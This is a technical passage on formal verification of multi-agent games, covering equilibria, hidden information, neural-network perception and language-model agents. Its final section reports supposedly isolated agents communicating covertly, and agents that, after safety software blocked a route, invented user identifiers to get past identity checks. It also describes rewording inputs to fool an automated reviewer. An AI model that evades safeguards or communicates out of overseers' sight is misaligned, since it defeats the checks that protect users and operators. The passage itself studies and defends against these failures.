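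The two-step radio game has a similar gap. With *q* = 0.5, each user succeeds with probability 1 in the best equilibria. A user that tosses a coin to decide when to transmit succeeds with probability at least 0.75, even if the other user only wants to block it. If it instead follows its part of either turn-taking equilibrium, a hostile user can reduce that probability to 0.5.

This can go wrong even when nobody is hostile. If each user follows the equilibrium in which it goes first, they collide, and if each follows the one in which it goes second, both wait and then collide in the last step. Maximising the total payoff doesn't help, because both equilibria have a total of 2. Someone has to announce which equilibrium applies, as network protocol designers do when they publish a standard. A user who expects the others to comply then has no reason to deviate.

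It is less clear why agents should play an equilibrium when nobody has announced one, especially if they come from different developers and don't know each other's goals. Parker suggests also studying Stackelberg equilibria, in which one agent commits to a strategy first and the others respond. This kind of equilibrium would suit an operator who can publish its own agent's strategy but cannot choose the other agents' strategies.

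If one organisation writes all the programs, it could choose the joint strategy with the highest total payoff. An equilibrium is still useful if the programs later run on devices with different owners, because no owner can then gain by reprogramming just one device. This conclusion about incentives depends on the model having the right goals and probabilities.

Several owners might still gain by acting together. In the investment game with *f* = 2, investing nothing is the only equilibrium, yet two players who both invest everything make a profit of about €3.33 each. The Nash condition doesn't cover this because it applies only to deviations by a single player. A modeller can test a profile against a particular group by fixing everyone else's strategies and solving the resulting MDP for the group's maximum total payoff. With ten agents there are 1,023 groups, so checking all of them is feasible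 for small models. But this test assumes that the members can coordinate and share their gains. In the investment game, each of the two investors would gain by investing nothing instead, so the pair might not keep investing.

An operator considering an equilibrium strategy can also compute the payoff it guarantees if the other agents ignore the equilibrium. Once that strategy is fixed, the others again face an MDP. In the stag hunt, player 1's guaranteed payoff is 0, which the operator can weigh against the equilibrium payoff of 6.

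### Equilibrium and worst-case strategies in the case studies

To measure the benefit of cooperation, Kwiatkowska and colleagues computed a worst-case strategy for one side, as if the other were hostile. They then kept that strategy fixed and calculated the lowest and highest results the other side could obtain. Compared with these results, at least one side gained from playing an equilibrium in every case study. Neither side lost in any case study but one, where the gains far outweighed the losses.

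With unlimited time, two robots crossing a grid from opposite corners can both arrive with certainty, which neither could guarantee if the other were hostile. Deadlines make cooperation harder. If there is only time for the shortest route, both robots have to take the diagonal, and on a grid with an odd number of squares per side they are likely to crash in the middle square. On an even grid they can swap places without ever occupying the same square. The model doesn't count this as a crash, though someone modelling real robots would probably want to.

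When the robots have slightly more time on an odd grid, the best equilibrium has one take the diagonal and the other take a detour. If both made the same choice, either would gain by switching. The robots therefore have unequal chances of arriving on time, although the game is symmetric.

In the Aloha protocol, users behave differently under the two approaches. A user that expects the others to cause collisions picks its sending time at random. Once the others have sent their messages or the deadline is close, it sends without randomising. In equilibrium, the users mostly take turns. When user 1 and a coalition of users 2 and 3 each want to minimise their expected sending time, the coalition lets user 1 go first. If user 1 fails but can retry immediately, the coalition waits again. Otherwise, it sends its own messages.

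Cooperation in Aloha also depends on the deadline. With two users, one lets the other send first. If that attempt fails and time is short, both send at once, even though they may collide, because waiting has become too risky for either. The two-step radio game ends in the same way if nobody has sent a message by the last step.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues also extended the radio game to three users with energy for several transmissions, where one user plays against a coalition of the other two. The goal was either to send as many messages as possible in a fixed number of steps or to send a given number of messages. The paper reports running times but no payoffs for this model, so it doesn't show how much the users gain by cooperating.

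For goals without a deadline, the most that any player could gain by leaving the computed equilibrium was also calculated. It was 0 every time, so these profiles were exact equilibria. This check is useful because the iteration has no proven error bound. Unlike the estimates for guarantees, those for equilibria can go down as well as up, so stopping early could leave them too high or too low.

### The cost of finding every equilibrium

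A matrix game has a single value, which linear programming finds quickly. A two-player game can have several equilibria, so PRISM-games finds all of them and compares the players' total payoffs to be sure of choosing the best. In an equilibrium, every action is either a best response or has probability 0. A constraint solver finds a strategy profile that satisfies this condition, excludes it, and searches again until there are no more. With *n* actions per player, there are (2ⁿ − 1)² ways to choose which actions the two players use, or more than 4.2 billion when *n* is 16.

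Kwiatkowska and colleagues timed the search for equilibria on standard test games. One game with 12 actions per player, in which the players do best by choosing different actions, had 523,251 equilibria. The faster of two solvers took an hour and 46 minutes to find them all, and the other had not finished after two hours. Factors other than the number of equilibria also affect the time. A randomly generated game with 16 actions and 81 equilibria took about 40 minutes, while a voting game of the same size with 61,441 equilibria took nine minutes.

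In the equilibrium calculations for the case studies above, no coalition has more than four actions in any state, but the program has to solve a game in most states at every step. The table compares the times for computing a worst-case guarantee and an equilibrium, in both cases for the expected time to finish:

| Model | States | Worst-case guarantee | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots, 8-by-8 grid | 3,970 | 4 s | 11 s |
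| Two robots, 12-by-12 grid | 20,450 | 25 s | 230 s |
| Two robots, 16-by-16 grid | 65,026 | 104 s | 3,284 s |
| Aloha network protocol | 3,334,681 | 4,151 s | 2,850 s |

For the robots, computing the equilibrium took more than twice as long as computing the guarantee on the small grid and over thirty times as long on the large one. In the Aloha model, where players rarely have real choices, the equilibrium took fewer steps and less time than the guarantee. Kwiatkowska and colleagues put the limit for a two-hour computation of equilibria at tens of thousands of states when players have choices in almost every state, compared with hundreds of thousands for guarantees.

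Combining a goal that has a deadline with one that doesn't requires more computation, because the program has to include a step counter in the state. For robots on an eight-by-eight grid, giving one of them a 16-step deadline increases the number of states from 3,970 to 67,525, and the calculation takes about an hour.

### Coordinating by a shared signal

A correlated equilibrium lets the players coordinate through a random signal, much as drivers do at a traffic light. The signal gives each player a recommended action, and the profile is an equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating from its recommendation while the others follow theirs. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium whose recommendations are independent.

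Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, brought this idea into formal verification, partly because such equilibria are easier to compute. The unknowns are the probabilities *p*(*a*, *b*) of whole joint actions. For player 1, the condition is that for each recommended action *a* and each alternative *a*′,

sum over *b* of *p*(*a*, *b*) · (*u*₁(*a*, *b*) − *u*₁(*a*′, *b*)) ≥ 0.

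The other players have conditions of the same form. Since these conditions don't multiply probabilities, linear programming can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total without listing all the equilibria, even with many players. In one test game with three players and four actions each, this took 0.08 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for the best Nash equilibrium. With eight players and two actions each, the search for a Nash equilibrium didn't finish within the 30-minute limit, while finding the correlated equilibrium took 0.3 seconds.

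The same paper introduces social fairness as an alternative to social welfare. A socially fair equilibrium minimises the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. A social-welfare equilibrium can favour some players heavily, which the paper argues may motivate the others to deviate. By definition, no player gains by deviating alone from an equilibrium, so this concern makes most sense for players who can hold out for a different equilibrium or refuse to take part.

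In one example, three cars are at an intersection, and car 2's path crosses those of cars 1 and 3. A car that gets through safely receives 5, and a car that gives way receives −5. If all three give way, each receives −10. A car that collides receives −100 or −1,000, depending on which car had the right of way.

| Equilibrium | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total, Nash or correlated | 5 | −5 | 5 |
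| Fairest Nash | −9.25 | −9.93 | −9.32 |
| Fairest correlated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, car 2 always gives way. In the fairest correlated equilibrium, the signal lets car 2 go half the time and the other two cars go the other half. In the fairest equilibrium without a signal, car 1 always gives way and the other two nearly always do, so usually nobody moves. Cars 2 and 3 collide about twice in a thousand times. All three cars do worse than car 2 does in the equilibrium with the highest total. This can happen because the fairness criterion only measures differences between payoffs, so it can select an outcome that is worse for every car. Other researchers instead maximise the lowest payoff, which would avoid this result.

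In the Aloha protocol, fairness worsens the total expected time much less. The social-welfare equilibria are the same with and without a signal: one user sends first and the others follow in turn, so the last user has the longest expected wait. In the fair correlated equilibrium, the signal picks who sends next, at first with equal probability and later favouring users who have had fewer chances to send. All users then have the same expected time, and the total is within 2% of the best. Without a signal, two users who want a fair equilibrium have to choose their sending times at random, which worsens the total more because they sometimes collide.

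Fair equilibria take longer to compute than those with the highest total payoff. The search for a fair correlated equilibrium with eight players reached the 30-minute limit, probably because of the encoding of the highest and lowest payoffs. One could instead minimise *t* − *s* while requiring every payoff to lie between *s* and *t*, which would keep the problem linear.

A signal lets agents choose between equally good equilibria, but someone has to provide it, and every agent has to receive it in time and trust it. These conditions are realistic for robots in one warehouse or devices that follow one network standard. Agents that meet without any common infrastructure would also have to agree on the signal. Even when a signal exists, an agent that ignores it can still harm the others, so a correlated equilibrium, like a Nash equilibrium, gives no worst-case guarantee.

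## Hidden information and neural-network agents

The algorithms for guarantees and equilibria assume that every player sees the full state of the game before choosing an action. They can therefore prescribe different actions in any two states, even if a real agent's sensors cannot distinguish them.

Suppose agent 2 parks a pallet in the left or the right corridor, and agent 1 then picks a corridor. Agent 1 arrives if its corridor is clear and crashes otherwise. The model has one state for each position of the pallet, and in both states agent 1 can take the other corridor, so the standard algorithm gives it a guaranteed probability of 1 of arriving. But if agent 1's camera cannot see into the corridors, it has to choose with the same probabilities in both states. It can then guarantee at most 1/2, by tossing a coin. An operator who required 95% and relied on the algorithm's result would approve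 a robot that agent 2 can cause to crash half the time.

Assuming that every agent sees the full state is dangerous only if the agents seeking the guarantee see less. If only their opponents see less, the guarantee still holds, because it covers every opponent strategy based on the full state, including those that ignore part of it, though it may be lower than necessary.

### Observations and beliefs

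A partially observable stochastic game extends a concurrent stochastic game by giving each player a set of observations and a function that maps each state to one of them. A player's strategy must then choose actions with the same probabilities after any two histories that look the same to that player. The modeller can represent a noisy sensor by including its latest reading in the state.

Suppose agent 1 has a sensor that identifies the clear corridor correctly with probability 0.8. With one reading, agent 1 can guarantee to arrive with probability 0.8. A second reading doesn't help, because if the two disagree, agent 1 has to guess. With three readings it can follow the majority, which is right with probability 0.896. If both corridors were equally likely to be clear at first, and *d* more readings have favoured left than right, the probability that the left one is clear is

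4ᵈ / (4ᵈ + 1).

This probability is agent 1's belief. It is 0.8 for *d* = 1, about 0.94 for *d* = 2 and about 0.98 for *d* = 3. The pallet has only two possible positions, but agent 1 can have infinitely many beliefs about it, and the agent's best action depends on its belief.

With an opponent, the belief also depends on how often agent 2 parks on the left, which agent 1 doesn't know. If agent 2's sensors are also imperfect, each agent has to consider what the other believes, including what the other believes about it. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, state that no general algorithms exist for computing values and strategies in such games.

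Hidden information makes the general problem unsolvable even with a single player. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide, for every MDP with hidden states and no deadline, whether some strategy reaches a target with probability above a given threshold. Partially observable games include these MDPs as a special case, so the result applies to the games too.

With a deadline, the problem is solvable but still hard. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that the one-player problem is PSPACE-complete if the deadline is no longer than the number of states. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that the problem for two cooperating agents with separate observations is NEXP-complete, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm.

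### Restrictions that help

A deadline helps because it leaves only finitely many sequences of observations. After three readings there are eight possible sequences, and a plan picks a corridor for each, so agent 1 has 2⁸ = 256 plans. A program can list both players' plans in a matrix and solve it by linear programming. With five readings, however, agent 1 has more than four billion plans.

Limiting the players' memory also helps. A strategy with limited memory consists of finitely many probabilities, so a general decision procedure for real numbers can determine whether suitable values exist, though such procedures are slow. The result applies only to strategies with that much memory, but these may be enough. In the pallet example, agent 1 could keep reading until one side leads by two. It only has to remember whether the readings are tied or which side is ahead by one. Its final choice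 is right with probability 16/17, about 0.94, after 2.9 readings on average.

A third option is to assume that one player sees everything. That player knows what the other has observed, so neither has to reason about the other's beliefs about beliefs. *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024) makes this assumption for games in which the less informed player observes its surroundings through a neural network. HSVI (heuristic search value iteration) keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each belief and narrows the gap where it matters most. The assumption suits worst-case guarantees, because an opponent who sees everything can do at least as much harm as one who doesn't.

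### What an agent knows

Logics of knowledge let a user write requirements about what agents know. The formula K₁φ means that φ holds in every state that agent 1 considers possible, given its observations. A user could require that a robot enter a corridor only if it knows that the corridor is clear, or that an attacker never know a secret key.

In both states of the pallet game, agent 1 has a strategy that is certain to succeed, so K₁⟨⟨1⟩⟩P≥1[F arrived] is true. Agent 1 therefore knows that some strategy works but doesn't know which one. A useful guarantee would require a single strategy that works in every state agent 1 considers possible. As with the drone, the difference is whether "there is" comes before "for every". Parker notes that logics with knowledge operators exist but that checking their formulas is difficult.

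### Neural networks for perception

Yan and colleagues combine neural networks with concurrent games in a model they call a neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic game. The environment has a continuous state, such as the exact positions of two vehicles. Each agent has a neural network that assigns the current situation to one of finitely many classes, called percepts. The rest of the agent is symbolic, meaning explicit rules determine which actions are available and how the agent's internal state changes. In each step, the agents act simultaneously, their internal states change probabilistically, the environment moves to its next state, and the networks produce new percepts.

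In their example, a red and a blue vehicle move around a square with sides of length 4 and two parking spots. A classifier assigns each position to one of 16 cells. In each step, a vehicle moves 0.5 up, down, left or right, or parks if its percept places it at a parking spot. The red vehicle tries to park at its chosen spot without crashing, and the blue vehicle tries to stop it. If both vehicles are heading for the same spot and the blue one appears closer, the red vehicle chooses again at random between the two spots.

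The model still assumes the agents see the full state. A strategy can depend on the exact positions of both vehicles, while the percepts affect only the available actions, the internal states and the rewards. The computed value may therefore be too high for a vehicle that must choose its actions from its percepts alone.

### Dividing a continuous space into regions

Value iteration can't store a separate number for each of infinitely many positions, so the program groups positions into regions. This works well for networks built from ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, the boundary between where each unit is off and on is a straight line. Yan and colleagues describe a parking network with ten such units, and ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 pieces. Within each piece, the borders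 between percepts are also straight, so every region with a constant percept consists of polygons, which a program can store as lists of linear inequalities.

Positions with the same percept can lead to different percepts later. For example, if the cell borders along one coordinate are at 1, 2 and 3, a vehicle at 0.7 that moves right by 0.5 enters the second cell, but a vehicle at 0.3 does not. The program therefore splits the first cell at 0.5, and the other cells at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. It then checks which positions lead to these new borders and finds 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. These are already borders, so it can stop with eight intervals.

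Any two points in the same piece now have the same rewards and, for each joint action, the same probability of reaching each piece. The program therefore only has to solve a matrix game at any one point in each piece. In the parking game, each vehicle can be in any of 8 × 8 pieces, which gives 4,096 combinations for each of the red vehicle's two possible targets.

The red vehicle receives 1,000 for reaching its spot without a crash, 500 for reaching it with one, and −1,000 for crashing on the way. The discount factor is 0.6 per step. Value iteration took 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds. This run used a simple classifier whose borders are the grid lines, instead of the ten-unit network. The network's borders are slanted and irregular, so copies shifted by 0.5 would not line up as neatly as the grid lines do, and the program would have to handle more pieces.

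Discounting makes the error easier to control than in hide-or-run. The error is at most 1.5 times the last change, provided the program measures that change in every piece. But discounting also affects the strategy, because a crash five steps from now counts as a loss of only about 78. In one area where the red vehicle can't avoid a crash, it delays the crash. In another, it moves to where its own rules will make it pick a new parking spot at random. A good discounted score therefore doesn't imply a low probability of crashing.

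The final strategy also distinguishes 64 positions for each vehicle, while the classifier distinguishes only 16, so a vehicle that relied on its current percept alone couldn't follow the strategy. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) removes this problem for one of the two players by basing that player's strategy only on its percepts and internal state. The method approximates the value for discounted rewards, but its operations on the regions require a lot of computation.

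### Two aircraft with neural advice

With a deadline and a known starting state, the program can follow every possible course of play and run the network in each situation that arises, so it doesn't have to divide the space. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to two aircraft on a possible collision course. The method works for any kind of network, but the result applies only to the given starting state.

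Each aircraft has a system called VerticalCAS, which every second issues one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". Its inputs are the difference in altitude, both climb rates and the time until the aircraft are close horizontally. It consists of nine networks, one for each previous advisory, each with seven hidden layers of 45 units. The pilot can follow the advisory with one of two accelerations or not accelerate at all. The model also records the pilot's trust in the system on a scale from 1 to 4. This trust level changes at random depending on whether the pilot complies.

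The pilots' rewards depend on safety, trust and fuel use. The table shows the Nash equilibria when changes in both pilots' trust are uncertain:

| Time until horizontal separation is lost | States | Time to build the model | Time to find the equilibrium | Difference in altitude | Advisories not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 251 | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 82 ft | 0% |
| 3 s | 3,174 | 4.4 s | 1.5 s | 123 ft | 0% |
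| 4 s | 36,639 | 1,497 s | 26.7 s | 199 ft | 20% |

Two aircraft count as nearly colliding if they are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, so two seconds are not enough to avoid a near collision here, but three are. With four seconds, the pilots have time to save fuel by sometimes ignoring the advice.

In a separate comparison, the aircraft reached a safe distance sooner in equilibrium than in a worst-case analysis. The result is plausible for two pilots who both want to avoid a collision, but it depends on both following the equilibrium.

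The number of states grows about twelvefold with each second. At that rate, ten seconds would produce around a hundred billion states, and the model allows for warnings up to 40 seconds ahead. Removing the deadline would not help, because then no algorithm can decide in general whether agents in a neuro-symbolic game can reach a target, even if nothing is random. Yan and colleagues cite a proof of this by Akintunde and colleagues.

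A backward search that picks the highest total at each stage can miss the best equilibrium of the whole game, as in the prisoner's dilemma followed by the stag hunt. Yan and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how far the resulting total can fall below the best. Their method repeatedly improves the strategies along one course of play while keeping the rest fixed. The total never falls, though it may stay below the best possible. In a small parking game without neural networks, the method raised the vehicles' total reward to −4.5 by finding an equilibrium that the backward search had missed.

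### Checking policies that already exist

So far the program has looked for good strategies itself. Developers often have a trained network that chooses the actions, and want to know how well it performs. Fixing that network's policy removes its choices from the game, which makes the calculation easier but the result narrower. In the original corridor game, suppose training has produced a policy for agent 1 that goes left 70% of the time:

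| What is fixed | What remains | Probability that agent 1 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Concurrent game | At least 0.6 if agent 1 plays optimally |
| Agent 1's policy | MDP for agent 2 | At least 0.415 |
| Agent 1's policy, and agent 2 always goes right | Markov chain | Exactly 0.741 |

The last figure is the highest, but it applies only to this pair of policies. If agent 2's developer retrains it, agent 1's probability of arriving could fall to 0.415. Littman's Q-learning soccer players had the same weakness.

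Fixing an agent's policy also removes the problem of information hidden from that agent, because the policy already uses only what the agent can observe. If the policy's memory has finitely many states, the modeller can add them to the state of the game. Opponents who see everything then face an ordinary MDP, so a routine check of one strategy replaces the undecidable search for a strategy.

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) fixes the policies of all agents in turn-based games. Starting from the initial state, the program runs the network of the agent whose turn it is and adds only the states that the chosen action can lead to. In one game, each agent repeatedly chooses between a safer and a riskier option. When the agents' choices were left open, the largest model that fitted in memory had 23 agents and about 100 million states. With fixed policies,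 a model with 100 agents had 100 states, and the check took about five minutes.

Even when the agents' policies are fixed, chance can produce too many states to check. Gross tried to check a full battle between two trained agents in the video game Pokémon, but the program had not finished after 24 hours. It could check the end of a battle, when the characters had 20 health points left instead of 100. That model had 6,720 states, but when the agents' choices were left open, the program ran out of memory at more than 31 million. Checking also gave figures that training rewards alone don't provide. One agent used its last healing item with probability 0.65, and in another game, three agents collecting coins on a four-by-four grid collided with probability 0.36.

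The method replaces a randomised policy with one that always takes the most likely action. In concurrent games, this replacement could give badly misleading results. If both agents in the corridor game go left with probability 0.51, agent 1 arrives with probability about 0.6. After the replacement, both always go left, and the computed probability is 0. If agent 2 instead goes right with probability 0.51, the true probability is still about 0.6, but the computed probability is 0.9.

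Networks with memory are harder to check, because their memory usually consists of real numbers and can take infinitely many values. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) study fixed policies with memory for one or more agents that see only part of their environment. They prove that checking requirements with a deadline is decidable when linear inequalities can describe the networks and the environment, and that checking requirements without a deadline is undecidable in general.

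Hosseini and colleagues' fastest method computes a range for each quantity at every step, but these ranges can be much too wide. In one example, a network has two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ between 0 and 1. At each step it adds max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁) to its memory and subtracts *x*₁ + *x*₂, but never lets the memory fall below 0. The first term never exceeds the second, so the memory stays at 0. But the range method bounds the two terms separately, and because the first can be as large as 1 and the second as small as 0, the upper bound on the memory grows by 1 each step. An exact method avoids this by tracking how the quantities depend on each other, but it takes longer. Hosseini and colleagues therefore use the ranges first to simplify the exact problem.

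For requirements without a deadline, the method searches for a set of situations that contains every starting situation and that the system can never leave. If the requirement holds throughout the set, it holds forever. In a standard test where an agent balances a pole on a cart, the method proved within 12 seconds that a network with two layers of 16 units always keeps the pole up. For a network with a single layer of 32 units, two of the four checks reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds.

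They also checked teams of two and four agents that had to spread out over a set of landmarks. Each agent's network had two layers of only eight units, and the checks covered at most nine steps, but the running time still grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

These checks assign no probabilities, so a landing program that crashes only in a very rare gust of wind would fail them, just like one that crashes every time.

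## Agents built on language models

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly sends text to a language model and carries out the action named in the reply, such as running a search, editing a file or writing to another agent. The text usually includes the task, the earlier actions and their results. A team of such agents looks like a concurrent stochastic game because several agents act at once, their goals may differ, and the results from both the models and the tools can vary. A guarantee computed from the game holds for the real team only under several premises.

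These premises are less demanding for the other agents than for the operator's own, because a guarantee for one agent holds for every strategy the others could follow. But the operator's own agent has to follow the strategy that the verification tool computed, and a language model won't necessarily do that. Ordinary software can draw each action from the computed probabilities and leave the language model to carry it out. Otherwise, the operator has to check how the agent behaves, as with trained networks.

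### A small enough set of states

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion texts of just two tokens. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) models text generation as a Markov chain with one state for each text. To limit the number of states, the method follows only the most likely next tokens at each step, for example until their probabilities add up to 0.9, and merges all the others into a final state. For Google's Gemma model, an average of three tokens is enough to reach that total.

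Keeping three continuations at each step gives 59,049 texts of ten tokens, which a model checker can easily handle. But if the continuations kept at each step hold exactly 0.9 of the probability, these texts have a combined probability of only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The checker would miss any harmful text in the remaining 65%.

A model of a team of agents has to describe events instead of text. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) points out that states should record only what matters for the requirement being verified. For example, a model for analysing a server's response time needs the queue length but not the amount of storage.

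*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), a safety monitor for language-model agents, builds its states from yes-or-no statements. In one example, a household agent must not stay out of the kitchen too long while the stove is on. Three statements are enough to define the states: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the time limit has passed. These give at most eight states, however long the agent's prompt is.

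These numbers multiply across a team. Six agents with eight combinations each have 262,144 joint states, and ten have over a billion. The six-agent model is already close to the size at which PRISM-games takes hours if the agents have choices in almost every state.

The statements may also omit something important, such as whether the pot on the stove contains water or oil. If the modeller doesn't know how an omitted detail affects the outcome, the game can let an opposing player choose the effect. AgentVerify takes a similar approach to the language model. According to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies...* (Khan, 2026), it allows the model to give any answer within a finite-state machine that the surrounding software defines. A safety property proved this way holds however badly the model answers, but the method can't prove anything that depends on the model usually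 answering well.

### Long contexts and memory

In the game, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the joint action. A language-model agent may act on something it read hours ago or saved in an earlier session. The game allows this if the agent is a player, because a player's strategy can depend on the whole history. Problems arise when the modeller replaces the agent's choices with fixed probabilities, or when stored information changes what an action does.

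Suppose an account locks after three wrong passwords. In 15 of 30 recorded runs, the agent has the right password in its notes and logs in at once. In the other 15, it has a wrong one and tries it three times. That makes 60 attempts with 15 successes, so a modeller who uses one probability for all attempts sets it at 1/4. After one failure, the modelled risk of a locked account is (3/4)², about 0.56, but the account is certain to lock. Recording thousands more runs would not correct this error, but estimating a separate probability for each attempt would.

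Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on statistical error assume that the states capture everything relevant, so the bounds don't cover errors from a state description that is too coarse.

If an agent's choices depend on its memory, the modeler can add the relevant parts of that memory to the state, such as whether the agent has a working password. An agent with no storage beyond its context window has finitely many possible memories, because the window has a maximum length, but there are far too many to list. The modeler can instead require that the agent get a fresh context at every step, containing only the current state. Its choices then depend only on that state, but it can't learn from earlier steps.

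### Actions missing from the list

"Every strategy" means every strategy that uses only the actions listed in the model. If the model omits an action of the operator's agent, the guarantee still holds as long as the agent never uses that action. But omitting another agent's action can make the guarantee false. In the corridor game, if agent 2 can also close both corridors, agent 1's guarantee falls from 0.6 to 0.

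A language-model agent with command-line access has far more options than a robot limited by its motors, because the single action "run a command" includes every program the agent can write. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other.

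Secret communication between agents affects some results but not others. A worst-case guarantee for the operator's agent already allows for all the other agents coordinating against it, so messages among them do not weaken the guarantee unless they reveal that agent's next move, in which case it fails. A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains by an agent that deviates alone, so a group that can exchange messages may find a profitable joint deviation.

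When modeling an agent as a player in a game, the details of an action can matter as much as its name. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a test of agents that handle customer transactions. Safety software blocked up to 94% of their unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the software blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as inventing user identifiers to get past identity checks. A game model with a single "look up customer" action would not distinguish a real identifier from an invented one. The test used two open language models and nobody has repeated it, so the percentages may be quite different for other agents.

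The best reply is to enforce the list. Software between the agent and its tools can refuse any call that the game model doesn't include, and a sandbox can cut off other channels. The software could also check each identifier against a register of valid ones. Dantas and colleagues recommend this check but did not find it in any of the systems they surveyed. The premise then depends on ordinary software, which engineers can inspect and test, instead of on the language model's behaviour.

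If the agent needs a command line, the modeller can treat "run a command" as one action and let the opponent choose the result from everything the sandbox permits. This may give a very low guarantee, but it holds as long as the sandbox enforces its limits.

### Copies that can predict each other

Agent 1 can guarantee 0.6 in the corridor game only if agent 2 can't foresee its coin toss. A language model's random choices usually come from a seed, a starting number from which a program computes "random" numbers. If agent 2 runs a copy of agent 1's model and knows its prompt and seed, it may be able to reproduce agent 1's choice and take the same corridor. Agent 1 then never arrives, so the value falls from 0.6 to 0. The same can happen if developers turn off random sampling to make an agent's behaviour reproducible.

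Even imperfect prediction does damage. Suppose agent 1 still picks each corridor half the time, but agent 2 predicts the choice correctly with probability *c* in every round. Agent 1's chance of arriving then satisfies

*v* = *c* · 0.5*v* + (1 − *c*) · 0.9, so *v* = 0.9(1 − *c*)/(1 − 0.5*c*).

This gives 0.6 if agent 2 is only guessing, 0.3 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.09 if it is right 95% of the time. An operator would have to measure *c* with the actual models and prompts.

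An outside source of randomness removes the problem more easily. The verification tool supplies the probabilities, and a separate program draws the action using a hardware random-number generator that the other agents can't read. The agent must also keep the draw secret until it acts, so it must not announce its plan in a shared log. A coalition whose strategy requires a shared coin needs a source that all its members can read but its opponents can't.

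Copies of a model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose two copies review each command, and each misses a dangerous one with probability 0.1. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability 0.01. If they always make the same errors, that probability is 0.1, and a modeller who multiplies the individual probabilities would underestimate it tenfold.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) presents a method for computing an upper bound on the probability that an agent violates a security policy. The bound holds however the uncertain events are correlated, so the method does not need to assume independence. For the two reviewers, such a bound would be 0.1. On standard tests with agents that use command lines and other tools, the method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier methods.

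### Probabilities that change

A worst-case guarantee remains valid after a developer updates another agent's language model, provided the update adds no new actions, because the guarantee already covers every way that agent might choose among its existing actions. But when the operator's own agent has its model updated, the operator has to repeat any check of that agent's behaviour. The operator also has to recheck any probability in the transition function that describes a language model, such as how often an automated reviewer approves faulty code, after that model is updated.

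Re-estimating a probability from *n* runs gives a margin of error of at most about 1/√*n* at 95% confidence. A margin of 0.05 therefore takes up to about 400 runs, and a margin of 0.01 takes up to about 10,000. A large model may contain thousands of such probabilities. Calinescu and colleagues combine logs and data from the running system with expert knowledge, which can reduce the number of new runs needed if the experts are right.

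Continuously revised estimates can lag behind changes in the system. Suppose a tool call succeeded in 900 of 1,000 runs, and an update then lowers its true success rate to 0.6. After 100 more runs, the observed success rate across all 1,100 runs would still be about 0.87. Discarding the old runs removes this delay but leaves only 100 runs to estimate from.

The modeller can also use a range for each probability. A study by He and Parker found that computing worst-case guarantees with such ranges took about as long as with exact probabilities. But a range estimated from the old version's runs may not contain the new version's probability. An operator who controls when updates happen can keep the old version until the new one has been through the same tests.

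Probabilities can also change without an update, because a language model's answer depends on what other agents write to it. An automated reviewer may approve 2% of faulty programs in ordinary tests, but an attacker who can keep rewording a submission may find a version the reviewer always approves. The 2% rate would then not apply to the attack. The modeller can let the opposing player choose the reviewer's answer, or estimate the probability from tests in which skilled attackers try to fool the reviewer.

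### Checking the policies of language models

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends Gross's method for trained networks to a language model's decisions in an MDP. For each state that the language model's choices can lead to, a program prompts the model for an action, describing only that state. A fixed seed ensures that the same prompt always gets the same answer. The result is a Markov chain, for which the model checker Storm computes the probability of failure.

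The tests covered five small open language models and three tasks. For comparison, the table also shows networks that learned each task through reinforcement learning:

| Failure | Probability for the five language models | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi runs out of fuel | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Walker on a frozen lake falls into the water | 0, 0.96, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Trader goes bankrupt | 0, 0, 0, 0.15, one unfinished after 5 hours | 0 |

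The walker on the frozen lake never reaches the goal, so the 0 reported for it is not a success. The lake is a four-by-four grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start, at least six moves away, but this model's chain has only four states. The walker moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways, so always choosing "up" from the top row would produce exactly the reported four states and ten transitions. A requirement to reach the goal without falling in would have exposed the problem.

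The program spent most of its time waiting for the language models. With one model, a 17-state chain took over four hours. At one second per answer, asking for an action in each of the 330,626 states of the largest robot game would take almost four days.

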